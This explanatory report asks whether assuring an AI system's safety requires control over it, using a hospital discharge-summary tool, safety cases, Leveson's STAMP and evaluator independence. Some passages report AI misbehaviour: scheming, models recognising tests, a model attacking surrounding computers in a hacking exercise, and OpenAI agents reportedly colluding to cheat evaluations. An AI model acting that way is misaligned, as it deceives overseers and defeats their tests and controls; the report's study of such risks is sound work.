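# Does assuring the safety of an AI system require control over it?

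## The parties behind an AI system and what safety assurance means

Most AI products come from more than one company. One company trains a model, a large file of learned numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Another may run that model on its servers, a third may write the software that customers see, and a fourth may have its staff use that software. Safety assurance means giving others justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has a long history in fields such as aviation. The safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that the analysis in such fields requires seeing the design, so the product's developers do much of it themselves. With an AI product, there may be no single company that sees the whole design.

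### Five roles and one example

Suppose a small firm sells hospitals a tool for drafting discharge summaries, the documents in which hospital doctors record a patient's diagnoses, treatment and follow-up for whoever treats the patient next. The firm has never trained a model. Its software sends each patient's notes to a model that another company trained and a cloud company runs, then shows the returned draft to a doctor, who corrects and signs it.

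The company that trained the model is the developer. The cloud company is the host, the small firm is the integrator, the hospital is the deployer, and the doctor is the user. The patient, who bears the harm if the summary omits a drug, has no part in the chain.

These are roles, and one company can fill several. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. Some cloud companies also train their own models. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes an organisation that runs AI on a machine in its own building, which makes it both host and user of the infrastructure. Statutes use their own labels, such as "provider".

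Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) worked under almost this arrangement in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which tested a drafting tool at a Dutch academic hospital in Groningen with about 1,300 beds. Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic patient records, was the integrator. OpenAI had trained the model, GPT-4o, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The hospital's researchers could neither choose another model nor reconfigure this one. Epic also treats its prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with the notes, as proprietary, so the researchers could publish only a general description of it.

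### The model, the system and the way in

The model is one part of the system the doctor uses, which also includes the prompt, the code that selects the notes, any filters on the output, the screen that shows the draft and, on a broad definition, the doctor who corrects it. Engineers can change the result by changing these other parts, without changing the model. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, Ganzinger and colleagues (2025) had a model write 25 summaries in German and found an average of 2.84 mistakes in each. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age for the patient. They suggested using ordinary software to calculate the age beforehand and include it in the data given to the model, which would not require changing the model itself.

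Even specialists blur the distinction between a model and the system around it. Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model lacks the ability to scheme (pursue hidden goals against its overseers). According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the safety case left it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails (the filters and rules that block unwanted behaviour). Reviewers cannot judge the claim without knowing which of these components it covers.

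The integrator can use a model in two ways. The first is through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that runs on another company's servers. The firm's software sends the notes and receives a draft, and the model stays on the host's servers. The second is to download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, which the firm can run on machines of its choice and retrain. The firm then becomes the host as well, and the developer cannot recall the file. So different companies hold the powers that make up control, such as the power to change or stop a system, in the two cases.

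### Assurance and the safety case

A system can be safe without being assured. The discharge tool might never hurt anyone, but the hospital would still lack assurance if nobody could show why it was safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety assurance as the study of how to communicate, assess and establish confidence that risk has fallen far enough.

The best-known tool of safety assurance is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a given context of use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers and health services have since taken it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that under the older approach, a company showed that its product followed a set of design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s,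 critics objected that a company could follow the rules without thinking through its own system's dangers. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the company's argument persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope fixes the system and the conditions under which the case holds, the objectives state what counts as safe enough, and the arguments and evidence have to show that the system meets those objectives within that scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, such as why a test score is good enough. People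 tend to leave the argument out. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument in between.

A safety case for the discharge tool might start from the top claim that, on the named wards of this hospital, with a doctor checking every draft before signing, patients face no more risk from wrong or missing information than when doctors write the summaries unaided. The wards and the doctor's check define the scope, and the comparison with unaided doctors is the objective, which is modest. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a highly capable general model and define unacceptable risk as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least a thousand people.

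Three sub-claims would support the top claim. The case is an illustration; no company has published it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model version in use makes serious errors or omissions in no more than a stated share of drafts | Blind comparison with doctors' summaries; test results and known failures of the model; a log of which version ran when | Hospital (comparison); developer (test results); host (version log) |
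| The firm's software sends the right patient's complete notes and flags drafts that conflict with them | The prompt; software tests; a list of known hazards with the remedy for each | Integrator |
| Doctors catch the serious errors that remain | Comparison of drafts with signed summaries; trials with planted errors; incident reports | Hospital |

The argument that joins the rows is a chain of failures. A serious error ends up in a signed summary only if the model makes it, the software misses it and the doctor misses it too:

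P(error in signed summary) = P(model errs) × P(software misses it, given the error) × P(doctor misses it, given that the software did)

In the Groningen study, two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each of 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary the model had written. The median total score, on a scale of 3 to 15, was 14 for both the doctors' and the model's summaries. But both raters trusted the doctors' version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and 20 of the model's summaries (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness. Ten of those 20 left out the clinical course, nine the management plan and five the medication details.

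The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week. If all of them had received drafts of the same quality, about 73 drafts would have been badly incomplete. About seven of those would still go out badly incomplete if doctors repaired nine in ten, and about 36 would if they repaired half. We don't know which estimate is closer, because Mehri and colleagues switched editing off to judge the drafts alone. In routine use at the same hospital, doctors must review and edit the drafts. The study is therefore decent evidence for the first row of the table but provides no evidence for the third. The raters reported no invented facts, but they didn't have access to the full patient record, so a plausible invention would have been hard to spot.

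The probabilities in the chain are conditional because one failure can make another more likely. Suppose the firm's check is a second request to the same model. Whatever led the model to skip a drug the first time may lead it to skip the drug again. Engineers call this a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues raise it for systems in which one underlying model both does the work and supplies the risk controls. Multiplying two separately measured failure rates would then underestimate the chance that both the work and the check fail.

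The table's last column shows why the supply chain matters. The small firm would have to write this safety case, but it holds only the evidence in the second row. The host holds the version log in the first row. That log matters because, as Lee and colleagues note, third parties maintain many of the models behind AI products and may update them without notice, so the system's owner cannot count on freezing the configuration it tested.

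England's health service already divides the safety paperwork between two parties. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that the standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to write a clinical safety case report and share it with the hospital. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital to assess the risks of using the system in its own setting, including any precautions the manufacturer has passed on to it. Shahidipour describes no separate role for the company that trained a model or the company that runs it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists AI as one reason for revising both standards, because the current versions do not address its risks adequately.

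People disagree about how much safety cases are worth. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they create false confidence, although most practitioners think they are effective. Feakins and colleagues defend the method but think AI researchers apply it too late. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without crashes are only one part of the argument for their safety. Cases for advanced AI mostly rest on tests of the finished model. This criticism is a bigger problem for an integrator than for a developer, because the integrator was not involved when the developer chose the training data.

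### Upstream and downstream

McDermid and colleagues distinguish upstream from downstream safety, which appear together in the first row of the table. Upstream safety is work on a general model apart from any particular application, such as testing whether it could help someone build a bomb or could itself evade human control. Teams use evaluations (standard tests of what a model can do) and red teaming, in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour. In downstream safety, the older discipline, engineers list the hazards of a product where it is used and trace each one back to the faults that could cause it.

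A model can stay below its developer's safety thresholds and still be unsafe in a particular use. The Google DeepMind framework that McDermid and colleagues examined set thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the automation of AI research. A model might stay below all of them and still omit a blood thinner from a discharge summary.

McDermid and colleagues use a humanoid robot to show how safety depends on context. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers must limit the force it can exert. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they come near. The safety of a language model also depends on how it is used, even when the model itself stays the same. If the model behind the discharge tool wrote advertising copy instead, a missing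 detail would do little harm. If a hospital sent the model's drafts straight to family doctors with nobody checking, the last factor in the chain above would rise to one. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) reports that Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in software safety, considers claims about a program's safety meaningless without its context.

Some measurements support this. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested several model families on multiple-choice radiology questions. Conditions of use, such as whether a model answered from memory or was given reference text, accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than model family did. However, multiple-choice questions are very different from ward work, and the best condition used reference text whose writers knew the right answer, so no hospital would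 match that result.

Upstream safety claims are still worth making, but they are hard to establish even for simpler parts. Car-industry standards allow engineers to analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle. One of the York engineers advised on such an analysis of an electric motor, which a carmaker might fit at each wheel, on the rear axle alone or in other layouts. Covering every arrangement proved harder than analysing one real design, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor. An upstream figure also cannot show by itself whether a system is safe enough. McDermid and colleagues mention tests in which tens of percent of attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded, whereas downstream targets are nearer one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. They observe that even this gap may or may not be acceptable, depending on the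 use.

They propose a modular safety case. The developer argues that the general model is safe, drawing on its evaluations. Others argue that the model is safe as adapted to a purpose, and that the whole system is safe in its setting, with each argument building on the one before it. Ideally, the developer would also give downstream engineers a list of the ways its model tends to fail, and they would work out what each failure would mean on a hospital ward.

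The small firm therefore has to vouch for a discharge tool whose central part it neither trained nor runs. Does assurance require control over the whole system, or can evidence and promises from the other companies substitute for that control? How do APIs, outside models and cloud hosting divide control in practice? If a summary leaves out a drug and a patient is harmed, which of these companies, or the hospital, should be held responsible?

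## What control over an AI system consists of

In engineering, control usually means managing a system's behaviour to reach a desired outcome despite disturbances. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, splits that work into monitoring and intervention. This split is too coarse for a product such as the discharge-summary tool, where one company may be able to switch the model off while another decides which wards use it. For assurance, it helps to divide control into five powers: to fix the system's configuration, to observe its behaviour, to change that behaviour, to limit who uses the system and for what, and to stop or withdraw it. Researchers in the field called "AI control" use the word more narrowly, for techniques to restrain untrusted models, including the very powerful systems that, according to *The Singapore Consensus on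 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), "may actively undermine attempts to control them".

### Five powers

A company can fix the configuration if it decides which version of each part runs and can keep that version running until it chooses to change it. If the firm can fix the configuration of the discharge tool it tests in March, doctors in June will still be using the version it tested. The firm can easily freeze its own prompt and code, but when another company hosts the model, whether the model can be frozen may be up to that company.

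Observing behaviour means seeing what goes into the system, what comes out and what happens afterwards. A good record for the tool would hold the notes, the version that ran, the draft and the summary the doctor signed. Comparing the draft with the signed summary shows which errors doctors catch. The errors they miss show up only if someone checks the signed summary against the patient's record or follows up with the patient after discharge. A firm that sees the drafts but not the signed summaries could count the model's omissions but not how many reached patients.

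If drafts keep leaving out blood thinners, the developer could retrain the model. The firm could instead tell the model in its prompt to list every current medicine, or write ordinary code that compares each draft with the prescribing record. Retraining may alter the model for every customer, whereas the firm's code affects only one product.

The hospital can limit use of the tool to doctors on two surgical wards, or ban its use for patients under 18. A ban in the staff handbook works only if people follow it. If the firm builds the ban into its software, so that the tool produces no draft for those patients, it works even when staff are too busy to check the handbook.

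Stopping the tool prevents new drafts but does not withdraw summaries already sent, so it is less useful the later it happens. The hospital could switch the tool off this afternoon and have doctors write summaries by hand. It could not unsend last week's summaries, but it could write to family doctors to correct them.

The powers overlap somewhat. For example, a company that can change the output filter can block every draft, which amounts to stopping the tool. They are still worth listing separately, because shorter lists leave out something important. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Those three verbs correspond roughly to limiting, changing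 and stopping. The definition omits observing and fixing, and without those nobody would know when to use the other three.

### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, the software-safety specialist who insists on judging a program in its context, has a theory that explains why. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2016) presents a model of accidents called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It starts from safety constraints, which set out what the system must never do. For the discharge tool, one constraint would be that no signed summary may leave out a medicine the patient still needs. In this model, accidents happen when the people and machinery around a system do not adequately enforce its constraints.

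An accident can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. The software on the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, treated noise from a sensor as a sign that the craft had touched down, and shut off the descent engines. The discharge tool could go wrong in a similar way if the firm's code sends the model the latest 50 pages of notes, as designed, and the blood thinner is on page 51. The model would summarise the pages accurately but leave out the drug. The tool's safety case would not count this accident, because the chain of failures in the safety case starts with a model error. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

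Enforcement works as a loop in which a controller acts on a process, sensors send back information about the result, and the controller uses it to decide what to do next. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies Leveson's methods to AI, explains that the controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. *Engineering a Safer World* takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in.

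"Model" here means the controller's representation of the process it controls, such as what state the process is in and how it responds. A thermostat's model needs only the room temperature, the target and a rule or two, while air traffic control needs a far larger model. Many accidents happen because the controller's model is wrong. For example, the captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the car deck doors were shut.

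The five powers cover only part of this list.

| Condition for control | What meets it | Example from the discharge tool |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | None of the powers; it has to come from the safety case or from management | No signed summary omits a medicine the patient still needs |
| Means of acting | Changing, limiting, stopping | Rewriting the prompt; closing the tool to one ward; switching it off |
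| Model of the process | Knowledge, which the power to fix the configuration keeps from going out of date | Knowing that drafts made from long notes tend to lose medicines |
| Way to observe | Observing | Comparing drafts with signed summaries |

A company could therefore hold all five powers and still fail to keep patients safe because it has no clear goal or misunderstands its tool. The table also shows why a company would keep the configuration fixed. If the host replaces the model overnight, what the company learned in March about the model's failings may no longer be true, and the company may not know that anything has changed.

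Something similar contributed to a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, which Leveson uses as her main example. Scientists had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactors during a restart. The catalyst's composition later changed, and nobody repeated the tests. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal the hotspots that formed. Operators thought the restart was going too slowly and added heat. The physical safety devices worked as designed until the pressure burst the vessels. After the explosion, three containment valves did not respond to remote control, and the fire kept people from closing them by hand straight away. One company ran this plant, and on paper it could fix, observe and stop the process. Giving one organization every power over a discharge tool would not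 guarantee that the tool was safe either.

There is still little evidence that Leveson's approach works better than older ones, and she concedes that there have been few scientific comparisons. In the one she rates highest, an experienced team at a fertiliser plant used HAZOP, the chemical industry's usual method for finding hazards. The team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is a good reason to doubt that HAZOP is complete, but it comes from only one plant. Barrett and colleagues use STAMP to list the ways people might lose control of AI systems, but they leave systems with no single controller for later work. AI products that involve several companies often have no single controller. Ashby's conditions are still useful for these products because they can be applied to each company in turn.

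### What control is easily confused with

A rough test separates the five powers from their neighbours: could the company do it tonight, without asking anyone?

Access to an AI system often falls short of control over it, and sometimes only lets a person observe some of what the system does. For example, an outside auditor who can send notes to a hospital's model for two weeks may discover that it drops medicines from long notes, but she cannot repair the model or take it off the wards.

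Knowledge of a system doesn't guarantee control over it. The developer's engineers may know exactly which kinds of notes confuse a model that customers have downloaded, but have no way to alter those customers' copies. Control is also possible with rather little knowledge. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that the operators of a nuclear reactor monitor its core through a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the inside. Engineers define a region of operation in which the plant stays safe (a "viability domain") and add a simple protection system, called a guard, to keep the plant within it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they want application builders to treat AI models as untrusted parts and check them from outside, through interfaces that let builders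 add these checks.

How much a guard helps with the discharge tool depends on what it has to check. Ordinary code can compare a list of medicines with the prescribing record. It cannot easily tell whether a paragraph on the patient's stay has left out something that mattered, and in the Groningen study missing accounts of the clinical course were twice as common as missing medication details. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that checking such open-ended work will probably take more AI. So a firm can make up for some of what it doesn't know about a model, but that may be the smaller part.

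Ownership is a matter of rights, and different companies own different parts of one product. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes an AI system as layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, with different parties holding rights in each. It proposes a register of who holds which layer, and notes that naming a downstream company as owner of the finished system does not make that company responsible for layers it cannot control. The firm might own the discharge tool outright, including its brand and code, and still be unable to keep last month's model running.

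A contract can give a company a promise about a power that someone else holds. Suppose the host promises the firm 90 days' notice before it retires a model version, which gives the firm time to test the replacement. If the host breaks the promise, the firm has a claim for breach of contract, but the wards are still left with an untested model. A contract can also hand over a real power, for instance by giving the firm a setting that keeps a version in place, and the result of the test is then different. Companies also tend to see no further along the supply chain than the parties they contract with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* adopts the term "accountability horizon" for this limit. The hospital has a contract with the firm but may have none with the developer, and may never learn that the developer has changed something.

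Authority is the right to decide or to give orders. When Leveson adds management to her control loop, she attaches responsibility to the controller and authority to its assigned actions, and makes accountability depend partly on feedback. An organisation can keep its authority but lose feedback, as Ontario's environment ministry did. In 1996 the province closed its public water-testing laboratories and left the work to private ones, without requiring them to report bad results to the ministry. It also cut 900 of the 2,400 staff who monitored and enforced environmental rules. The ministry still had a mandate to protect public health, but it had lost much of its information about water quality. In 2000, *E. coli* bacteria contaminated the water supply of the town of Walkerton. A health regulator with the right to ban a discharge tool could similarly lack information if hospitals did not have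 to report errors to it. Conversely, a host's engineer may be technically able to read patients' notes that she has no right to see. EU product liability rules also give "manufacturer's control" a meaning of its own.

### Three hard examples

A supplier might be able to switch the model off at any moment but keep no logs, perhaps for the good reason that the drafts contain medical records. It would hold the most drastic of the five powers but could not tell when to use it, so someone else would have to monitor the drafts and report problems quickly. If an update doubled the estimated 73 or so badly incomplete drafts a week at the Groningen hospital, and complaints took two weeks to arrive, doctors would receive about 146 extra bad drafts before the supplier switched the model off.

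No control system performs better than its measuring channel, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, so keeping a log of the wrong things would help little. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators sent a command to a valve, and their display indicated that it had moved when it had not, because engineers had wired the display to show only that power had reached the valve. Similarly, a dashboard may show that the supplier answered 99.9% of requests without showing whether the answers were safe.

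A customer that can read every output but change nothing has no control over the model. How much control it has over the discharge tool depends on where the output goes. If each draft waits for a doctor, the hospital can discard it, write the summary by hand and tell its staff to stop using the tool. The hospital then has a good deal of power over what patients receive, even though it can't change the software. If the software sends drafts straight to family doctors, the hospital can only watch, and perhaps send corrections afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against drawing a system's boundary too tightly around the equipment or the algorithm. This example shows that doing so can hide a control as well as a hazard.

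A firm that has downloaded a model's weights and can alter them at will is a harder case to judge. It has all five powers over its own copy: it can keep a version for years, log everything, retrain the model, restrict it and delete it. But it does not know how the developer trained the model, so it is less able to predict what its own changes will do. Retraining the model to list every medicine might make it worse at something the firm never thought to test. The firm also cannot tell whether the model was trained on its test cases, in which case good scores would prove little.

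The Ariane 5 rocket is a useful comparison. Its engineers reused guidance software from Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different path, which violated an assumption in the software, and the rocket was lost shortly after launch. Nothing in Leveson's account suggests that the engineers lacked the power to change the code. Their understanding of its behaviour was no longer correct. Knowing how a model was trained may help less than one would hope, though, because Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers, including the developer's own, lack a detailed understanding of how learned models work. The downloading firm is better described as having strong control and weak knowledge than as having no control, and careful testing can give it some of the knowledge it lacks.

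### Several controllers at once

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single party controls the whole AI supply chain, and the users who best understand how they will use a system may not know about failures that companies further up the chain have already found. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a similar problem in a customer-service chatbot, where the model provider, the application developer and the user each control different components and may not see the others.

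*AI Supply Chains* (2025) turns this into a formal definition of "dispersed control". Suppose that a different organisation runs each component *v* of a product, and chooses the function h_v by which that component turns inputs into outputs. Control over *v* is dispersed across *m* steps of the chain if

there are changes to the functions of components up to *m* steps upstream of *v* such that no new choice of h_v restores *v*'s original behaviour.

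If a model update merely puts the medicines at the end of the draft, the firm can rewrite its code to move them back. If an update makes the model unable to cope with long notes, the firm may be unable to restore the old drafts, whatever code it writes. The definition captures a real aspect of dependence on a supplier, but it considers only whether some irreversible change is possible. If switching the model off counts as one, almost every product built on a hosted model meets the definition, however careful its supplier is. A hospital would also want to know how likely such a change is, how much of it the firm could undo and how quickly.

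Sharing control has its own dangers. *Engineering a Safer World* cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened where two groups worked on the same thing, although such areas made up a small part of the activity. At one steelworks, a signal between the blast furnace and the transport department stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. A typing error on a software tape caused the loss of a Milstar military satellite. Nobody had tested the tape because every group assumed that another group was doing so. The 67% figure shouldn't be applied to software, but the same mistake could happen with the discharge tool if the firm assumes that doctors check the medicines while the doctors assume that the software does.

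Each power also comes in degrees. A firm may be able to delay a model update by six months but not refuse it. It may see every draft or only one in a hundred, and it may be able to stop the tool within a minute or only after a meeting. So several parties can often be said to control the same AI system. Suppose a patient's summary should list a blood thinner. The developer has some control over whether it does, because it can retrain the model, and so does the host if it chooses which version runs. The firm can add a check against the prescribing record, and the hospital can stop the ward from using the tool. The doctor can type the drug in before signing, which gives her the most direct control over this summary but almost none over later drafts.

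## The argument that assurance requires control

The firm behind the discharge tool holds only some of the five powers over it, but the hospital wants the firm to vouch for the whole tool. A short argument suggests that the firm cannot do so:

1. A safety claim concerns how a system will behave in a stated use over a stated period.
2. Test evidence supports the claim only while the system and its use stay as they were in the tests, or while someone catches the changes and reassesses the system.
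3. Only a party with control over the system can secure that.
4. So whoever makes the claim must have control.

The argument is strongest when the firm tests the tool in March and the host replaces the model in May. The firm's results then apply to a model that no longer runs, and the firm cannot bring it back. But each premise has exceptions, and "whoever makes the claim" could mean several parties.

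### What a safety claim covers

The discharge tool's safety depends on where and how a hospital uses it, so a safety claim has to name a use. Bloomfield and Rushby think the same dependence explains why the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Engineers still expect the software to meet general standards of quality, as they expect the metal to. Bloomfield and Rushby find that much of the discussion of AI assurance covers only this general quality.

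A certificate can make a narrower claim than the argument assumes. An assessor with no control over the tool could certify that a named version of it produced 20 badly incomplete drafts out of 292 on 3 March. That would stay true whatever the host did in May. But the hospital's doctors will be reading drafts in June, so the certificate would be of little use to the hospital unless someone added that the tool and the patients will be much the same in June as in March, which is the kind of claim the argument is about.

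The longer the period a safety claim covers, the more changes there are to keep track of. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases for advanced AI that cover only a "deployment window". In older industries, engineers maintain the safety case until they retire the system, and people in the field call a case that nobody maintains "shelf-ware". If Feakins and colleagues are right, whoever vouches for the discharge tool has to follow its changes for years, so their lack of control over it is a bigger problem.

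### How far test results carry

Nobody has a good general rule for how much a system can change before its test results no longer apply. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the tested settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary for more reasons as a test widens from a model to a system and then to several AI agents.

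In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported testing how readily a model attacked the computers around it during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The exact figure deserves some caution because OpenAI designed the test itself, after an incident that had embarrassed it. Still, if the software around a model can matter that much, the small firm could undo its own March results by rewriting its prompt, so the host's changes aren't the only ones that count.

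Some claims stay true after such changes. Suppose the firm's code holds back any draft whose list of medicines differs from the prescribing record. The firm can then claim that no draft that omits a recorded medicine reaches a doctor, whichever model wrote it. With a worse model, the code would block more drafts, but the claim would still be true. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind. The claim covers only medicines, and it depends on nobody altering the checking code. But the firm controls that code, so instead of needing to control the model, it needs to control something much smaller. An inability claim, which says that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm, may hold even after the developer has lost control of the model.

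### Who can keep the results relevant

A firm that downloads an open-weight model does not need control over the developer, because nothing the developer does later changes the firm's copy. Anyone with a copy can compare checksums to confirm that the file is the same one that was tested. A checksum is a short string computed from the file, and it would almost certainly be different if even one number in the file had changed.

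The March results depend on how the hospital uses the model as well as on the model file. If the hospital adopts a new template for its notes, or opens the tool to intensive care, the frozen model will be processing kinds of notes that nobody tested it on, and the March results may no longer apply. The firm may have no say in either decision.

Detecting a harmful change can also partly substitute for preventing it. Suppose the host may replace the model without warning, and every night the firm runs the same 292 sets of old notes through it. At the rate in the Groningen study, about 20 drafts would be badly incomplete. If a new model doubled the rate, the firm would count about 40. Chance alone would typically move the count by about four, so the firm would notice by morning and could switch the tool off. At the Groningen hospital, a doubled rate would mean about 73 extra bad drafts a week.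 Doctors would have received about ten of them before the firm could switch the tool off, compared with about 146 if it had waited two weeks for complaints.

Scoring the drafts is the hard part. In Groningen, clinicians did it by hand, but few hospitals could spare clinicians to score 292 drafts every night. The firm would need software or another model, which would make errors of its own, and the scores would cover only the failures that someone had thought to look for. Detection also works best when harm builds up one draft at a time, because a nightly check comes too late if a single failure can do all the damage in an hour.

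The controller may also be another company that has obligations to the firm. The host could promise to keep the March version running until September, and the firm could list that promise in its safety case as an assumption. The host might break that promise, but companies rely on suppliers' promises all the time, and a host with many customers has reasons to keep its word.

Control still matters in these cases, because in each one somebody can notice or prevent a relevant change before it does serious harm. The argument's mistake is the assumption that whoever does this must be the party making the claim.

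### Whose control the conclusion calls for

The conclusion could mean that the claimant needs control, that an outside assessor needs it, or that someone accountable needs it. These requirements are very different in practice.

If the argument means that the claimant must control the system, it is too strong. A firm can justify a claim about a tool whose model it does not control if it has a nightly test and an off switch, or if the model's host has committed to keep a version running. But the firm must be able to learn when the grounds for its claim no longer hold, and then to warn the hospital and withdraw the claim. A firm that would never hear about a model change should claim no more than the result of its March test.

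More plausibly, somebody answerable must hold the powers, meaning somebody who has a duty to the claimant, the customer or the public to use them and faces consequences for failing to. For the discharge tool, the host might keep the version fixed, the firm might maintain the checking code, and the hospital might decide which wards use the tool. None of them controls all of it, but together they could keep the March results relevant.

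This weaker requirement still rules out some products. If the host may change the model at any time without telling anyone or owing anyone an explanation, and the firm has no test that would reveal the change, then the firm has no grounds for a claim about June, however good its March results were. A drawback of the requirement is that dividing the powers among answerable parties allows the same neglect as at the steelworks, where two departments each waited for the other to repair a signal. The safety case would have to name who watches for each change and who acts on it.

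### Why assessors should not have control

The idea that an assessor needs control is the easiest of the three to reject, because people already trust assessors who have none. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how aviation authorities in the US and Europe audit the records that makers of aircraft software have to keep. The authorities can refuse approval, but they do not write the software or fly the aircraft.

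An assessor who could redesign the system would be judging her own work. In safety-critical engineering, how independent a system's verifiers must be from its builders depends on how much harm a failure could do. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others made similar demands for AI. They want AI companies not to own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control. So an assessor does need control over her own report.

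Two current arrangements show how hard this is to maintain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and is paying for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the letter's signatories consider such ties disqualifying. OpenAI has accepted Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, as one of its assessors. Goodfire also plans to debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. If Goodfire helps to repair a model and then assesses it, it will be assessing its own repairs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

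An evaluator can depend on a developer without being paid by it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took no payment when it investigated OpenAI with Redwood Research in the summer of 2026. But reading the evidence took so much computing that the investigators used an estimated $400,000 of credit from OpenAI, as SC Media UK reported in *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. I doubt that this swayed them, but they could not have done the same work without OpenAI's goodwill.

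### What assessors need to see

An assessor who cannot change a system depends on what its owner lets her see. The shallowest access is black-box access, where she sends the model requests and reads the answers. Deeper access can include the weights, the training data, and the owner's internal tests, monitoring records and staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out why testing a finished model from outside falls short. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, gives three reasons:

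- Some of the most serious dangers may arise inside the company, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use.
- Models may recognise that they are under test, so that their good behaviour proves little.

Apollo is not neutral, because it is one of the organisations that companies would hire or let in. But its first two points don't depend on any disputed theory of AI. For example, nobody can find out through an API whether a company reads its own alarms.

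How much access an assessor needs depends on the claim. She could check much of the discharge tool's safety case with sample notes, the host's version log and signed summaries. She would need far more access to check a claim that a developer's training did not teach a model to deceive. METR said in October that researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR also wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

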